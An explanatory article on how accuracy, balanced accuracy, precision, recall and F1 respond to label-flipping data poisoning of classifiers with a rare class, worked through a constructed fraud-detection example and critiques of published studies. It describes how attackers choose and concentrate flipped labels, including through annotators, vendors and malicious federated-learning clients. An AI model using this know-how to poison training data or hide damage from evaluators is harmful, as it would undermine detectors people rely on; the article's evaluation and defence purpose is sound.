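# Evaluation metrics for data-poisoning attacks on classifiers with a rare class

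## Flipped labels, rare classes and the counts behind every metric

Label flipping is a simple form of data poisoning, the family of attacks that corrupt training data. The attacker changes the labels of training examples and leaves the rest of each example unchanged. Researchers measure the damage with the same metrics they use for ordinary models, such as accuracy, precision and recall. When the attack affects a rare class, these metrics can give very different results. For example, a fraud detector that has begun to miss most frauds may score almost as well as before on some metrics.

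A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as fraudulent or legitimate for a payment, or car, truck or tram for a recorded vehicle. It learns from a training set of past cases, each with features (for a payment, the amount, the time and the country of the card) and a label, which is the class that someone has recorded as correct. Most classifiers compute a score for a new case, often an estimated probability. With two classes, they classify the case as positive if the score is above a decision threshold. Developers then test the classifier on cases kept out of training, called the test set, and compare its output with their labels.

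A rare class is one with few examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists fraud among payments, rare diseases in medical records and defects on a production line. Models tend to do well on common classes and badly on rare ones, while their overall performance stays satisfactory. But the rare cases are often the important ones, because a missed fraud costs money and a missed disease goes untreated. In two-class problems, the rare class is usually the positive one.

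### Kinds of label flipping

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. A targeted attack changes the predictions for a small number of cases. Label flipping can serve either aim, but using it for an availability attack may require poisoning a large percentage of examples.

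An attack on a whole class lies between these two. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call it a single-class attack, in which the model fails on one class but keeps its performance on the others. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, call the same attack targeted. In their terms, the attacker picks a source class, whose examples receive a wrong label, and a target class, which supplies that label. In one of their experiments, the source class is dog and the target class is cat.

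In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy by 7.05 percentage points and its macro-F1, a score that averages over the classes, by 7.16 points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy on the same data. The logistic regression model's two scores fell by similar amounts, as one would expect from indiscriminate damage to ten classes of similar size. Vassilev and colleagues regard availability attacks, which degrade overall performance, as usually detectable from standard metrics, but the same can't be assumed of an attack on one rare class.

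An attacker can choose one class to poison and still pick examples from it at random. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) drew truck clips uniformly at random from traffic recordings and relabelled them as cars. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, do not separate the choice of class from the way examples are selected. They say that random flips lower accuracy across all classes and specific flips cause errors in one.

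Choosing which labels to flip requires far more of the attacker than flipping labels at random within a class, which requires only access to the labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) assumes that the attacker knows the system and its training data perfectly and that every flip is equally hard to make. The attacker looks for the set of flips that raises the test error most. One method treats the labels as continuous numbers and moves them step by step in the direction that increases the error; another builds candidate sets of flips by breadth-first search. Such results describe a worst case.

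*BadLabel* (2023) traces label flipping to 2010 work by Barreno and colleagues, who labeled harmless emails as spam. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Biggio and colleagues used both random and adversarial flips in 2011 against support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with a boundary.

Random flips by an attacker also differ from ordinary label noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that a poisoner can make a fixed number of changes and chooses where to make them, whereas under noise a chance process determines which examples can be changed. In the standard model, random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability, below one half, whatever its class. In a dataset of 10,000 transactions with 100 frauds, noise at a rate of 1% would on average mark 99 legitimate payments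 as fraudulent and one fraud as legitimate. An attacker with the same 100 flips could erase every fraud label. A model's tolerance of random noise at a given rate is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker who makes as many changes.

### Who can change the labels

Annotators are the most direct source of wrong labels. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports on paid crowd workers who had to mark Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Several prolific workers answered at random or by a fixed rule, without reading the posts. Agreement between annotators was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches, below the expected 0.7975. These workers had passed the platform's usual filters, which required an approval rate of at least 98% and a record of at least 1,000 tasks. They wanted quick pay and were not trying to attack a classifier, but because most posts belonged to "neither",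 random answers added wrongly labelled posts to the two small classes. Dahme considers deliberate mislabelling by a compromised annotation vendor or an insider who can write to the label files.

Attackers can also corrupt labels through data suppliers, since many developers never see the labelling. Zhao and colleagues point to open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a less obvious route through antivirus software, whose verdicts often serve as training labels for malware detectors. The attacker submits modified programs to the labelling service and observes which ones receive a wrong verdict. A detector's developer may later collect those programs with their labels, so the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems. This goes beyond strict label flipping because the attacker also alters the programs. Labels can also be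 wrong without an attacker. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) warns of this now that developers widely use language models to write labels.

Federated learning gives attackers a third route. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* as a way to train on data that stay on people's devices. In each round of the version that Tolpegin and colleagues use, a server sends the current global model to the participants, called clients. A selection of them train it on their own data and return the new parameters, which the server averages into the next global model. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check the labels. A malicious client only has to relabel the source-class examples on its own device and then follow the protocol. It doesn't need to know the model's design or anything about other clients' data.

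### Two flip rates

The size of an attack depends on what one divides by. The poisoning rate is the number of flipped labels as a share of the whole training set. The within-class flip rate is the same number as a share of the class that the attacker took them from. If a class makes up a share π of the training set and the attacker relabels a fraction φ of it, then

poisoning rate = π × φ.

If 1% of examples are frauds, flipping the labels of 40% of them changes 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4% of all labels, and flipping every fraud label changes only 1%. This overall poisoning rate indicates how hard the flips are to find. At a rate of 0.4%, 40 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a defender who re-checks 500 at random should expect to find two of them. The within-class rate, which is the share of frauds flipped, is a better guide to how the attack affects the rare class.

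Published work reports flipped labels both as a share of one class and as a share of the whole dataset. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models that read a table of labelled rows at the moment of prediction, the attacker relabels a fraction of the malicious rows as benign, so the rate is a share of one class. Dahme's headline figure is a share of the whole dataset. After 48 labels were flipped, or 0.5% of some 9,600 clips, the model classified nearly every truck in the test data as a car. But the training set held only about 182 trucks, so the attack flipped roughly 26% of them. (The 9,600 clips also include test data; if the whole dataset was split as the trucks were, the share of training labels is nearer 0.7%.) Calculating the within-class rate also exposes a problem in the same results, where a row for a 2% attack lists 192 flipped trucks, more than the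 training set contained.

Studies of federated learning often also report the share of clients that are malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues spread their data evenly and at random over 50 clients, and every malicious client relabelled all its source-class examples. If 10% of clients are malicious in this setup, the within-class flip rate is about 10% and, with ten classes of equal size, the poisoning rate is about 1%.

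The correspondence fails when clients hold different mixtures of classes, as they did in a sketch experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026). Malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. When five of the ten clients were malicious, they flipped 296 labels, which made up 2.4% of the 12,310 training labels and 21.4% of the circles. The attack success rate, here the share of test circles that the model called donuts, was 0.6%, the same as without an attack. A different draw of three malicious clients held far more circles. They flipped 888, or 64.3% of the class, and the attack success rate rose to 12.6%. When all ten clients were malicious and every circle was relabelled, it reached 97.8%. These are single runs in which the clients trained only the last layer of the network, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The ordering is still clear enough, and it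 follows the within-class flip rate rather than the number of malicious clients.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics

Nearly every metric in this field starts from the confusion matrix, a table that sets the true class of each test case against the predicted one. With two classes it has four cells. For fraud detection, true positives (TP) are frauds that the model flags and false negatives (FN) are frauds that it misses; false positives (FP) are legitimate payments that it flags and true negatives (TN) are those it lets pass. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, give the usual formulas for most of the following:

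- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive cases that the model finds, also known as the true positive rate or sensitivity.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
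- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags.
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], the mean of the recalls of the two classes.
- AUC-ROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs, where each pair consists of one positive and one negative case and the right order gives the positive the higher score.

With more than two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls of all the classes. *Harnessing interpretable deep learning to predict resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a study of drug resistance in bacteria, uses balanced accuracy because ordinary accuracy can mislead when classes differ in size.

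AUC-ROC is calculated from the classifier's scores, while the other metrics on the list need only the four counts at one decision threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Some papers, including *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025), leave the term for ties out of the formula. This has no effect when all scores differ, but it gives too low a value when many cases share a score. The same paper also misprints the recall formula, with TN in place of TP. Beddar-Wiesing and colleagues caution that even precision, recall and accuracy are not defined the same way everywhere, so it is worth checking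 a paper's formulas before comparing its numbers with another's.

### The fraud example

A small constructed case makes it possible to follow the metrics by hand. A test set holds 10,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. The features separate these into three groups, and every transaction in a group receives the same score:

- Group A has 40 transactions, of which 32 are frauds.
- Group B has 80 transactions, of which 48 are frauds.
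- Group C has 9,880 transactions, of which 20 are frauds.

The training data have the same composition. The attacker could not change the test labels, which would have made the counts unreliable. The model learns the class probabilities in its training data exactly and flags a transaction when the probability of fraud exceeds 50%. When trained on correct labels, it estimates that probability at 80% in group A, 60% in group B and 0.2% in group C, so it flags the transactions in A and B.

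The attacker now relabels a random subset of the training frauds as legitimate, so each group loses the same share of its frauds on average. This lowers the fraud probability the model learns for every group. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

| Training labels | Groups flagged | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | A and B | 80 | 40 | 20 | 9,860 |
| 30% of frauds relabelled | A | 32 | 8 | 68 | 9,892 |
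| 40% of frauds relabelled | none | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |

The two attacks flip 30 and 40 labels in a training set of 10,000. After 30 flips, the model misses 48 of the 80 frauds it used to catch, and after 40 it misses all 80. A real model estimates probabilities with some error and produces many more than three scores, so its detections would fall more gradually.

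## Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy counts every test case equally, so each class affects it in proportion to its size. Suppose class k makes up a share wₖ of the test set and the model classifies a fraction Rₖ of that class correctly. Rₖ is the recall of class k. The correct answers in that class then make up wₖ × Rₖ of all test cases, and adding up the classes gives

accuracy = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ.

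*Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a study of when premature babies can come off a ventilator, derives the two-class version from the confusion matrix. Both a clean model and a poisoned model take the same clean test set, so the shares are identical for the two, and subtracting one sum from the other leaves

loss of accuracy = sum over classes of (share of the test set × loss of recall).

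If the attack doesn't lower recall on any other class, accuracy can fall by at most the source class's share of the test set times its clean recall, because recall can't fall below zero. The drop is smaller if recall on the other classes improves, but it can exceed this limit if their recall gets worse.

In the fraud example, frauds make up 1% of the test set and the clean model finds 80% of them, so the limit is 0.80 percentage points.

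| Training labels | Fraud recall | Legitimate recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 80% | 99.60% | 99.40% | 0.898 |
| 30% of frauds relabelled | 32% | 99.92% | 99.24% | 0.660 |
| 40% of frauds relabelled | 0% | 100% | 99.00% | 0.500 |

The actual loss in accuracy after 40 flips is only half the limit. The poisoned model misses 80 frauds that the clean model caught, which lowers accuracy by 0.80 points, but it also avoids 40 of the clean model's false alarms, which adds back 0.40 points. Accuracy therefore falls only from 99.40% to 99.00%, even though the detector no longer detects anything.

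The size of the fall in accuracy also depends on how the test set was put together. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes accuracy as strictly tied to the class shares of one particular dataset. If frauds made up 5% of the test set, the same clean model would score 98.6% and the model that flags nothing would score 95.0%. The fall would be nine times as large, with no change in either model.

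The same sum matters for federated-learning defences in which clients report the current model's accuracy on their own data. A client that has flipped its labels will report low accuracy, because the model's predictions don't match those labels. But *AntiFLipper* (2025) points out that an honest client's expected report is the sum of the model's accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of that client's data. An honest client with an unusual class mix can therefore look suspicious. With the clean fraud model, an honest client whose data were half frauds would report about 90%, compared with 99.4% for one with the usual mix.

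### When accuracy rises, and when the limit fails

Accuracy goes up whenever an attack removes more false alarms than correct detections. This can't happen in the fraud example, because the clean model flags only groups that are mostly frauds. Many real detectors flag cases at much lower probabilities, since a missed fraud costs more than an unnecessary check.

Suppose the bank flags any transaction with a fraud probability above 20%, and group B has 160 transactions instead of 80. It still has 48 frauds, because the extra 80 transactions are legitimate payments moved from group C. The clean model flags groups A and B, catching 80 frauds and raising 120 false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.60%. If the attacker relabels 40% of the training frauds as legitimate, the learned probability in group B drops from 30% to 18% and the model stops flagging it. Fraud recall falls from 80% to 32%, but accuracy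 rises to 99.24% because the model misses 48 more frauds and raises 112 fewer false alarms.

Rare events in real data produce the same effect without any attack. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) forecasts coups and other irregular changes of national leaders, which occur in 0.17% of its observations. Its predictions have an accuracy of 98.8%, but predicting "no" every time would score 99.8%, so an attacker who made the model always predict "no" would raise its accuracy by one percentage point. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that readers can miss this when a paper doesn't state its class sizes. An accuracy of 97% looks good, but with one rare case for every hundred common ones, a classifier that always picks the common class gets about 99%.

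The limit fails when the attack also harms the common class. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning lowered an insurance-fraud model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and its fraud recall from 88% to 47%. If the model had still classified honest claims as well as before, a 41-point loss of recall would have lowered accuracy by 22.7 points only if 55% of the test set were fraudulent. The F1 score for honest claims also fell, from 0.98 to 0.85, so the attack harmed both classes. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the clean accuracy, recall and fraud F1 together imply that about 8% of the claims were fraudulent, while the same metrics after poisoning imply about 20%.

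Accuracy is a reasonable way to detect broad damage of this kind. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports a similar result on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, where flipping 10% of the labels lowered one linear model's accuracy by 6.60 points and its macro-F1 by 6.80 points.

### How imbalance can make a model look robust

Researchers who test defences against poisoning often report only overall accuracy. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that only 4% evaluated clients separately. They list reliance on global accuracy as one of six common pitfalls, partly because it does not show performance on individual classes.

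To measure the effect, Khan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally large classes, among 100 clients. The server combined the clients' updates with a trimmed mean, a defence that discards the most extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest. The researchers then removed 90% of the examples from nine of the classes, leaving 5,000 training images in class 0 and 500 in each of the others. The malicious clients manipulated their model updates directly, without changing any labels. This attack is stronger than label flipping and aims to harm all classes, so the experiment is evidence about the metrics but not about how much damage flipped labels would do.

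| Training data and metric | Clean | Attacked | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced, overall accuracy | 70.82% | 42.66% | 28.2 | 40% |
| Imbalanced, overall accuracy | 68% | 48% | 20 | 29% |
| Imbalanced, mean per-class accuracy | 52% | 27% | 25 | 48% |

Judged by overall accuracy, the model with imbalanced data looks more robust: it loses fewer points and ends up with a higher score. Mean per-class accuracy, which is balanced accuracy under another name, gives a different picture. The imbalanced model loses nearly half of its clean score, and at 27% it is well below the 42.66% of the balanced model. (With equal classes the two metrics coincide, so the balanced model needs only one row.)

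Class 0 accounts for most of the discrepancy. Its recall fell from 86.2% to 64.3% in the imbalanced data, but from 75.8% to 17.3% in the balanced data. The model was more robust on the class with ten times as many examples, and that class carried the most weight in the score.

We can check these numbers with the accuracy identity. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, class 0 makes up 10/19 of it, or about 53%. The clean recalls then give an overall accuracy of 68.2%, which matches the published figure. The recalls under attack give about 45%, but the published figure is 48%, so one of the attacked figures is probably slightly off. Even if accuracy fell to 45%, the drop would still be smaller than the balanced model's, so the comparison would still be misleading.

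### The truck experiment

Dahme's truck experiment shows that accuracy can remain stable under label flipping. A small neural network learned to sort traffic recordings into six classes, with cars making up about 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Flipping the labels of 48 training trucks, about 26% of the total, led the network to classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, on average over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both with and without the attack.

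Dahme explains the result by arguing that wiping out a class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, whatever the model or attack. This is the limit derived above, but it omits the condition that the other classes are unharmed. The share should also be measured on the test set, while Dahme defines it on the training set. With a random split the two shares are nearly equal, so this difference matters little for trucks.

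A bigger concern is that we can learn little about this network from its accuracy of 87.6%. A program that answered "car" every time would score about 84%. The clean network scores only three or four points higher, and that difference equals its correct answers on the other five classes minus the cars it gets wrong, both as percentages of the test set.

The paper also doesn't report how many trucks the clean network recognised. The reported clean attack success rate is roughly 0%, so hardly any trucks passed as cars, but the network could have misclassified them as buses or trams. If the clean network had good recall on trucks, a collapse in that recall should have been visible in the accuracy. The published rates fit a test set with 39 trucks, since 95.7% is 112 out of 117 over three runs. If Dahme split the other classes in the same way, the whole test set had about 1,440 clips. A clean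 network with 80% recall would have got 31 trucks right, and the poisoned one at most about two. Losing those 29 correct answers would lower accuracy by 2.0 points.

Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. The poisoned network may have gained about as many correct answers on other classes as it lost on trucks, for example by no longer mistaking cars for trucks, much as the fraud model gains from fewer false alarms. Or the clean network may have recognised few trucks to begin with, so the attack could not have lowered accuracy much. Recall for each class would show which explanation is right. Dahme argues that a loss of up to 2.9 points would be hidden by the variation between training runs, but reports that variation only for the attack success rate, not for accuracy.

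The attack is also surprisingly strong. After 48 flips, about 134 correctly labelled trucks remained in the training set. A model that learned probabilities exactly, like the one in the fraud example, would reduce each truck's probability by 26%. If "truck" and "car" were the only plausible classes, a truck would change class only if the clean model had put its probability of being a truck below about 68%. To explain the result, nearly every truck would have to be such a borderline case. Real networks trained on so few examples don't learn probabilities this exactly, and Dahme suggests that too few correct trucks remained for the network to learn a coherent representation of the class. But the training set probably contained only about 154 bicycles, and the paper doesn't report how well the network recognised those either.

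Flipping more labels did not raise the success rate, which was 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% again in the setting that lists an impossible 192. In a second attack, Dahme also stamped a white square onto the relabelled trucks' spectrograms, the images of sound that the network takes as input. The network then classified 37 of 39 test trucks (94.87%) as cars, with or without the square. A network that almost never predicts "truck" would produce this pattern, whatever the cause.

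Another small problem is that the public record of the recordings, Parineh's *MELAUDIS* (2024), has a different author and title from the reference in Dahme's paper. The basic claim still holds despite these problems, because the identity guarantees that accuracy is insensitive to a class of this size. But the experiment can't show how much the 48 flips reduced truck recognition.

### Accuracy in a recent intrusion study

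Newer work still relies on accuracy for label flipping. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two models that take labelled rows as context, on network traffic. It measures an attack success rate for backdoors, where a planted pattern triggers the wrong answer, but for label flipping it measures only accuracy on unmodified test rows.

At the highest flip rate, 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9% on the first of two datasets, while TabICL scored 88.2%. TabICL's results varied widely across the five trials, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. On the second dataset, TabPFN-2.5 scored 99.6% and TabICL scored 86.9%.

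The attacker only relabelled malicious rows as benign, so most of the errors were probably missed attacks. The share of attacks that TabICL missed depends on the class mix of the 1,000 test rows, which the paper doesn't state. If all errors were missed attacks, an accuracy of 88.2% means that TabICL missed 24% of attacks if half the test rows were attacks, and 59% if a fifth were. The 2,000 context rows were half malicious and half benign in every run, so the study doesn't test a rare class, and its high accuracies at low flip rates are not evidence that these models would still detect a rare class when labels are flipped.

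### Balanced accuracy as a remedy

Balanced accuracy replaces the class shares with equal weights. With K classes,

loss of balanced accuracy = (sum of the losses of recall) / K.

In the fraud example, accuracy falls by 0.40 points, while balanced accuracy falls from 0.898 to 0.500. Opitz shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy after rescaling all classes to the same size. It also estimates the chance of a correct answer on a case drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. A classifier that ignores its input scores 1/K on average. In the traffic data, always answering "car" gives an accuracy of about 84% but a balanced accuracy of 0.167.

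With two classes, balanced accuracy gives the same information as Youden's J, the sum of the two recalls minus one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which recommends the metric for comparing language models that grade other models' output, gives the conversion as J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. In the fraud example, J falls from 0.796 to 0.319 and then to zero, the value for a detector with no skill. Neither measure depends on the class shares, so adding more legitimate payments of the same kind to the test set wouldn't hide the attack.

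Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so individual errors have unequal weights when the classes differ in size. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for medical image analysis, relates balanced accuracy to an expected cost in which errors weigh more the rarer their class. With 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments, one missed fraud counts as much as 99 false alarms, which may or may not match a bank's priorities.

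Balanced accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which reports on a challenge to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that a low false positive rate can still mean an unmanageable number of false alarms when the disease is rare. A fraud detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a balanced accuracy of 0.925, better than the clean model's 0.898. But it would raise 495 false alarms to catch 90 frauds, while the clean model raises 40 to catch 80.

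#### Many classes and few test cases

Balanced accuracy is less sensitive to the loss of one class when there are many classes. If a class's recall falls from 80% to zero, balanced accuracy drops by 0.40 with two classes, 0.13 with six and 0.08 with ten. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that Khan and colleagues also use, has 62 classes, so the drop would be 0.013. Balanced accuracy would then be hardly better for detecting the attack than accuracy was in the truck data. When all classes are equally large, as in the ten-class data of Tolpegin and colleagues, balanced accuracy equals accuracy and so adds no information.

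It also gives a lot of weight to a recall that may rest on few cases. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) stresses that recall on a test set is only an estimate of the model's true recall, and that researchers often ignore this when the rare class is small. If n independent rare cases are in the test set and the true recall is R, the standard error of the measured recall, its typical deviation by chance, is

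√(R × (1 − R) / n).

With 100 frauds and a recall of 80%, the standard error is 0.04 for recall and about 0.02 for balanced accuracy. Reducing the error in recall to 0.025 would take 256 frauds. *Extending Machine Learning to Predict Unbalanced Physics Course Outcomes* (2020), which predicts which students will get low grades, found by experiment that the test set for one of its outcomes needed a similar number of rare cases, 260. At 80% recall, the 39 test trucks in Dahme's study give a standard error of 0.064 for recall.

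Noise in balanced accuracy is a poor reason to go back to accuracy, though. In the fraud example, accuracy has a standard error of only 0.08 points, but the attack also changes it very little. After 30 flips, accuracy falls by about two of its standard errors and balanced accuracy by about twelve. The noise becomes a serious problem for weak attacks and very small classes. With ten frauds in the test set, the standard error of balanced accuracy is 0.06, and an attack that lowers fraud recall by ten points would shift the score by 0.05.

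#### Subgroups inside the rare class

Balanced accuracy weights the classes equally, but not the subgroups within them. Just as accuracy is the average of the class recalls weighted by class size, the recall of the rare class is the average of its subgroups' recalls weighted by subgroup size. Suppose ten of the 100 test frauds are refund frauds, and the clean model catches eight of them. An attacker who makes the model miss all ten lowers fraud recall from 80% to 72%, balanced accuracy from 0.898 to 0.858 and accuracy from 99.40% to 99.32%. Balanced accuracy falls by only two standard errors, even though the model has become useless against refund fraud.

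Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced attacks on such natural subgroups in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop them. The attacks are hard to notice because the victims are ordinary cases that need no planted trigger. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a label-flipping version, in which the attacker tries to maximise damage inside the subgroup and minimise it outside.

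The usual metrics can overlook small subgroups even when a model has not been poisoned. In *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023) converted 16 multi-class datasets into two-class problems by merging the smaller classes into one rare class. They cut these classes down so that each subgroup was half the size of the one before. They then trained random forests and compared balanced accuracy on the full test set with balanced accuracy on the common class plus a single subgroup. Across the datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.970 for the largest subgroup and 0.555 for the smallest. Some of this gap arises because the largest subgroup supplies most of the rare cases in the full test set, which is also why a failure in a small subgroup barely affects the score.

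Standard corrections for imbalance, such as duplicating rare examples in the training data, widened the gap for balanced accuracy. Giving each subgroup equal influence on the metric narrowed the gap, to correlations of 0.883 and 0.688. Bellinger and colleagues used only one kind of classifier and built the subgroups artificially, so the numbers may differ for real subgroups. Their weighting also requires the tester to know which subgroup each rare case belongs to. A bank that records only "fraud" or "legitimate" couldn't use it to find the missing refund frauds.

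## Precision, recall, F1 and attack success rate

Precision, recall and F1 exclude true negatives, which are the legitimate payments that a fraud detector correctly lets pass. F1, for example, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The 9,860 true negatives that keep accuracy high in the fraud example therefore do not affect these metrics. How the metrics respond to an attack depends mainly on the direction in which it flips labels. Relabelling frauds as legitimate makes the model miss frauds, while relabelling legitimate payments as fraud makes it raise false alarms.

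### Flips out of the rare class

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 |
| 30% of frauds relabelled | 0.800 | 0.32 | 0.457 |
| 40% of frauds relabelled | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Recall falls because the model stops flagging group B after 30 flips and group A after 40. Precision rises from 0.667 to 0.80 when the model stops flagging group B. A model's precision is the average share of frauds in the groups it flags, weighted by group size. The clean model flags group A, where 80% of payments are fraudulent, and the larger group B, where 60% are. The flips lower every learned probability by the same factor, so the model first stops flagging the group with the smaller share of frauds, much as it would with a higher decision threshold.

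If the model learns probabilities exactly and the attacker flips the labels of randomly chosen frauds, precision can't fall until the model flags nothing, when it becomes undefined (0/0). Real models don't learn probabilities exactly, and flipped labels can also change how they rank cases, so precision may fall in practice.

A rise in precision can mislead a bank, because precision is the easiest of these metrics to measure in daily operation. Investigators check the payments the model flags and soon know which were fraudulent. Nobody checks the payments it lets pass, so the bank learns of a missed fraud only if someone complains. After 30 flips, the bank would find that 80% of its alerts were real frauds, up from 67%, and might conclude that the detector had improved. The number of alerts is a better warning sign, since it drops from 120 to 40 per 10,000 payments.

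F1 falls because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Even with perfect precision, F1 can't exceed 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. At a recall of 32% this limit is 0.485, so higher precision could not have hidden the drop in recall.

### Flips into the rare class

Randomly flipping legitimate labels to fraud has little effect in the fraud example. Relabelling 1% of legitimate payments (99 flips) raises the learned fraud probability in group C from 0.2% to 1.2%, far below the 50% at which the model flags a payment. The attacker would have to relabel nearly half of all legitimate payments before the model flagged the whole group.

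Concentrated flips are much more effective. Suppose that 200 payments in group C, all legitimate, go to one online shop that the model can recognise. If the attacker relabels 120 of them as fraud in the training data, the model learns a fraud probability of 60% for the shop and flags all 200 of its payments in the test set. False alarms rise from 40 to 240. The model still catches 80 frauds, so recall stays at 0.80, but precision falls from 0.667 to 0.25 and F1 from 0.727 to 0.381. The bank must investigate four alerts for every fraud it catches, up from 1.5.

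Precision is so sensitive here because the common class is so large. If π is the share of frauds in the test set, R the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f).

With 100 frauds and 9,900 legitimate payments, each percentage point of false positive rate adds 99 false alarms, about as many as there are frauds. In the shop example, the false positive rate rises only from 0.4% to 2.4%. Balanced accuracy, which was useful against flips in the other direction, barely changes, from 0.898 to 0.888. Accuracy falls by 2.0 percentage points, five times as much as when the model stopped detecting fraud.

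### The class ratio of the test set

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated within one class, so they don't depend on how many frauds the test set contains, but precision and F1 do. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* derives the precision formula above from Bayes' theorem and recommends using it to calculate precision at other class ratios. The following table applies the formula to the clean fraud model and the model trained after 30 flips, changing only the class ratio.

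| Frauds in test set | Clean precision | Poisoned precision | Clean F1 | Poisoned F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.887 | 0.485 |
| 1% | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.457 |
| 0.1% | 0.165 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.301 |

On a test set with equal classes, the clean model's precision is about 99.5%. A bank relying on this figure would expect one false alarm in every 200 alerts, but in practice one in three alerts would be false.

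In the last row, the poisoned model has the higher F1. When fraud is this rare, the clean model raises about five false alarms for each fraud it catches and the poisoned model about two and a half, which outweighs the poisoned model's lower recall. The poisoned model scores higher whenever fewer than about one payment in 740 is fraudulent. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* demonstrates such reversals for pairs of ordinary classifiers and warns that researchers could pick the class ratio at which their own method wins. In a poisoning study, the test set's class ratio could make a successful attack look harmless or even beneficial when measured by F1.

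Removing cases until the test set has the right class ratio throws away information. A balanced version of the fraud test set would keep only 100 of the 9,900 legitimate payments. These would contain, on average, 0.4 of the clean model's false alarms, so about two times in three the measured precision would be exactly 1. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* tested this approach on a model that picks out agama lizards among the photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection. One image in 1,000 showed an agama. The researchers removed other images at random until the share was one in 100, which left 5,000 images, and repeated this 30 times. The curves of precision against recall differed considerably from one draw to the next. Keeping every image and adjusting precision by formula avoids this extra error.

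The formula's accuracy still depends on how well the test set measures the two rates. The same paper proves that if recall and the false positive rate each lie within some relative error of their measured values, then precision at any class ratio lies in a band no wider than the larger of those two errors. In the fraud example, the false positive rate is the less precisely measured of the two. The clean model's 40 false alarms have a standard error of about 6, or 16%, and the poisoned model's 8 have one of about 3, or 35%. An attack that makes a model flag fewer cases therefore also makes its precision harder to measure.

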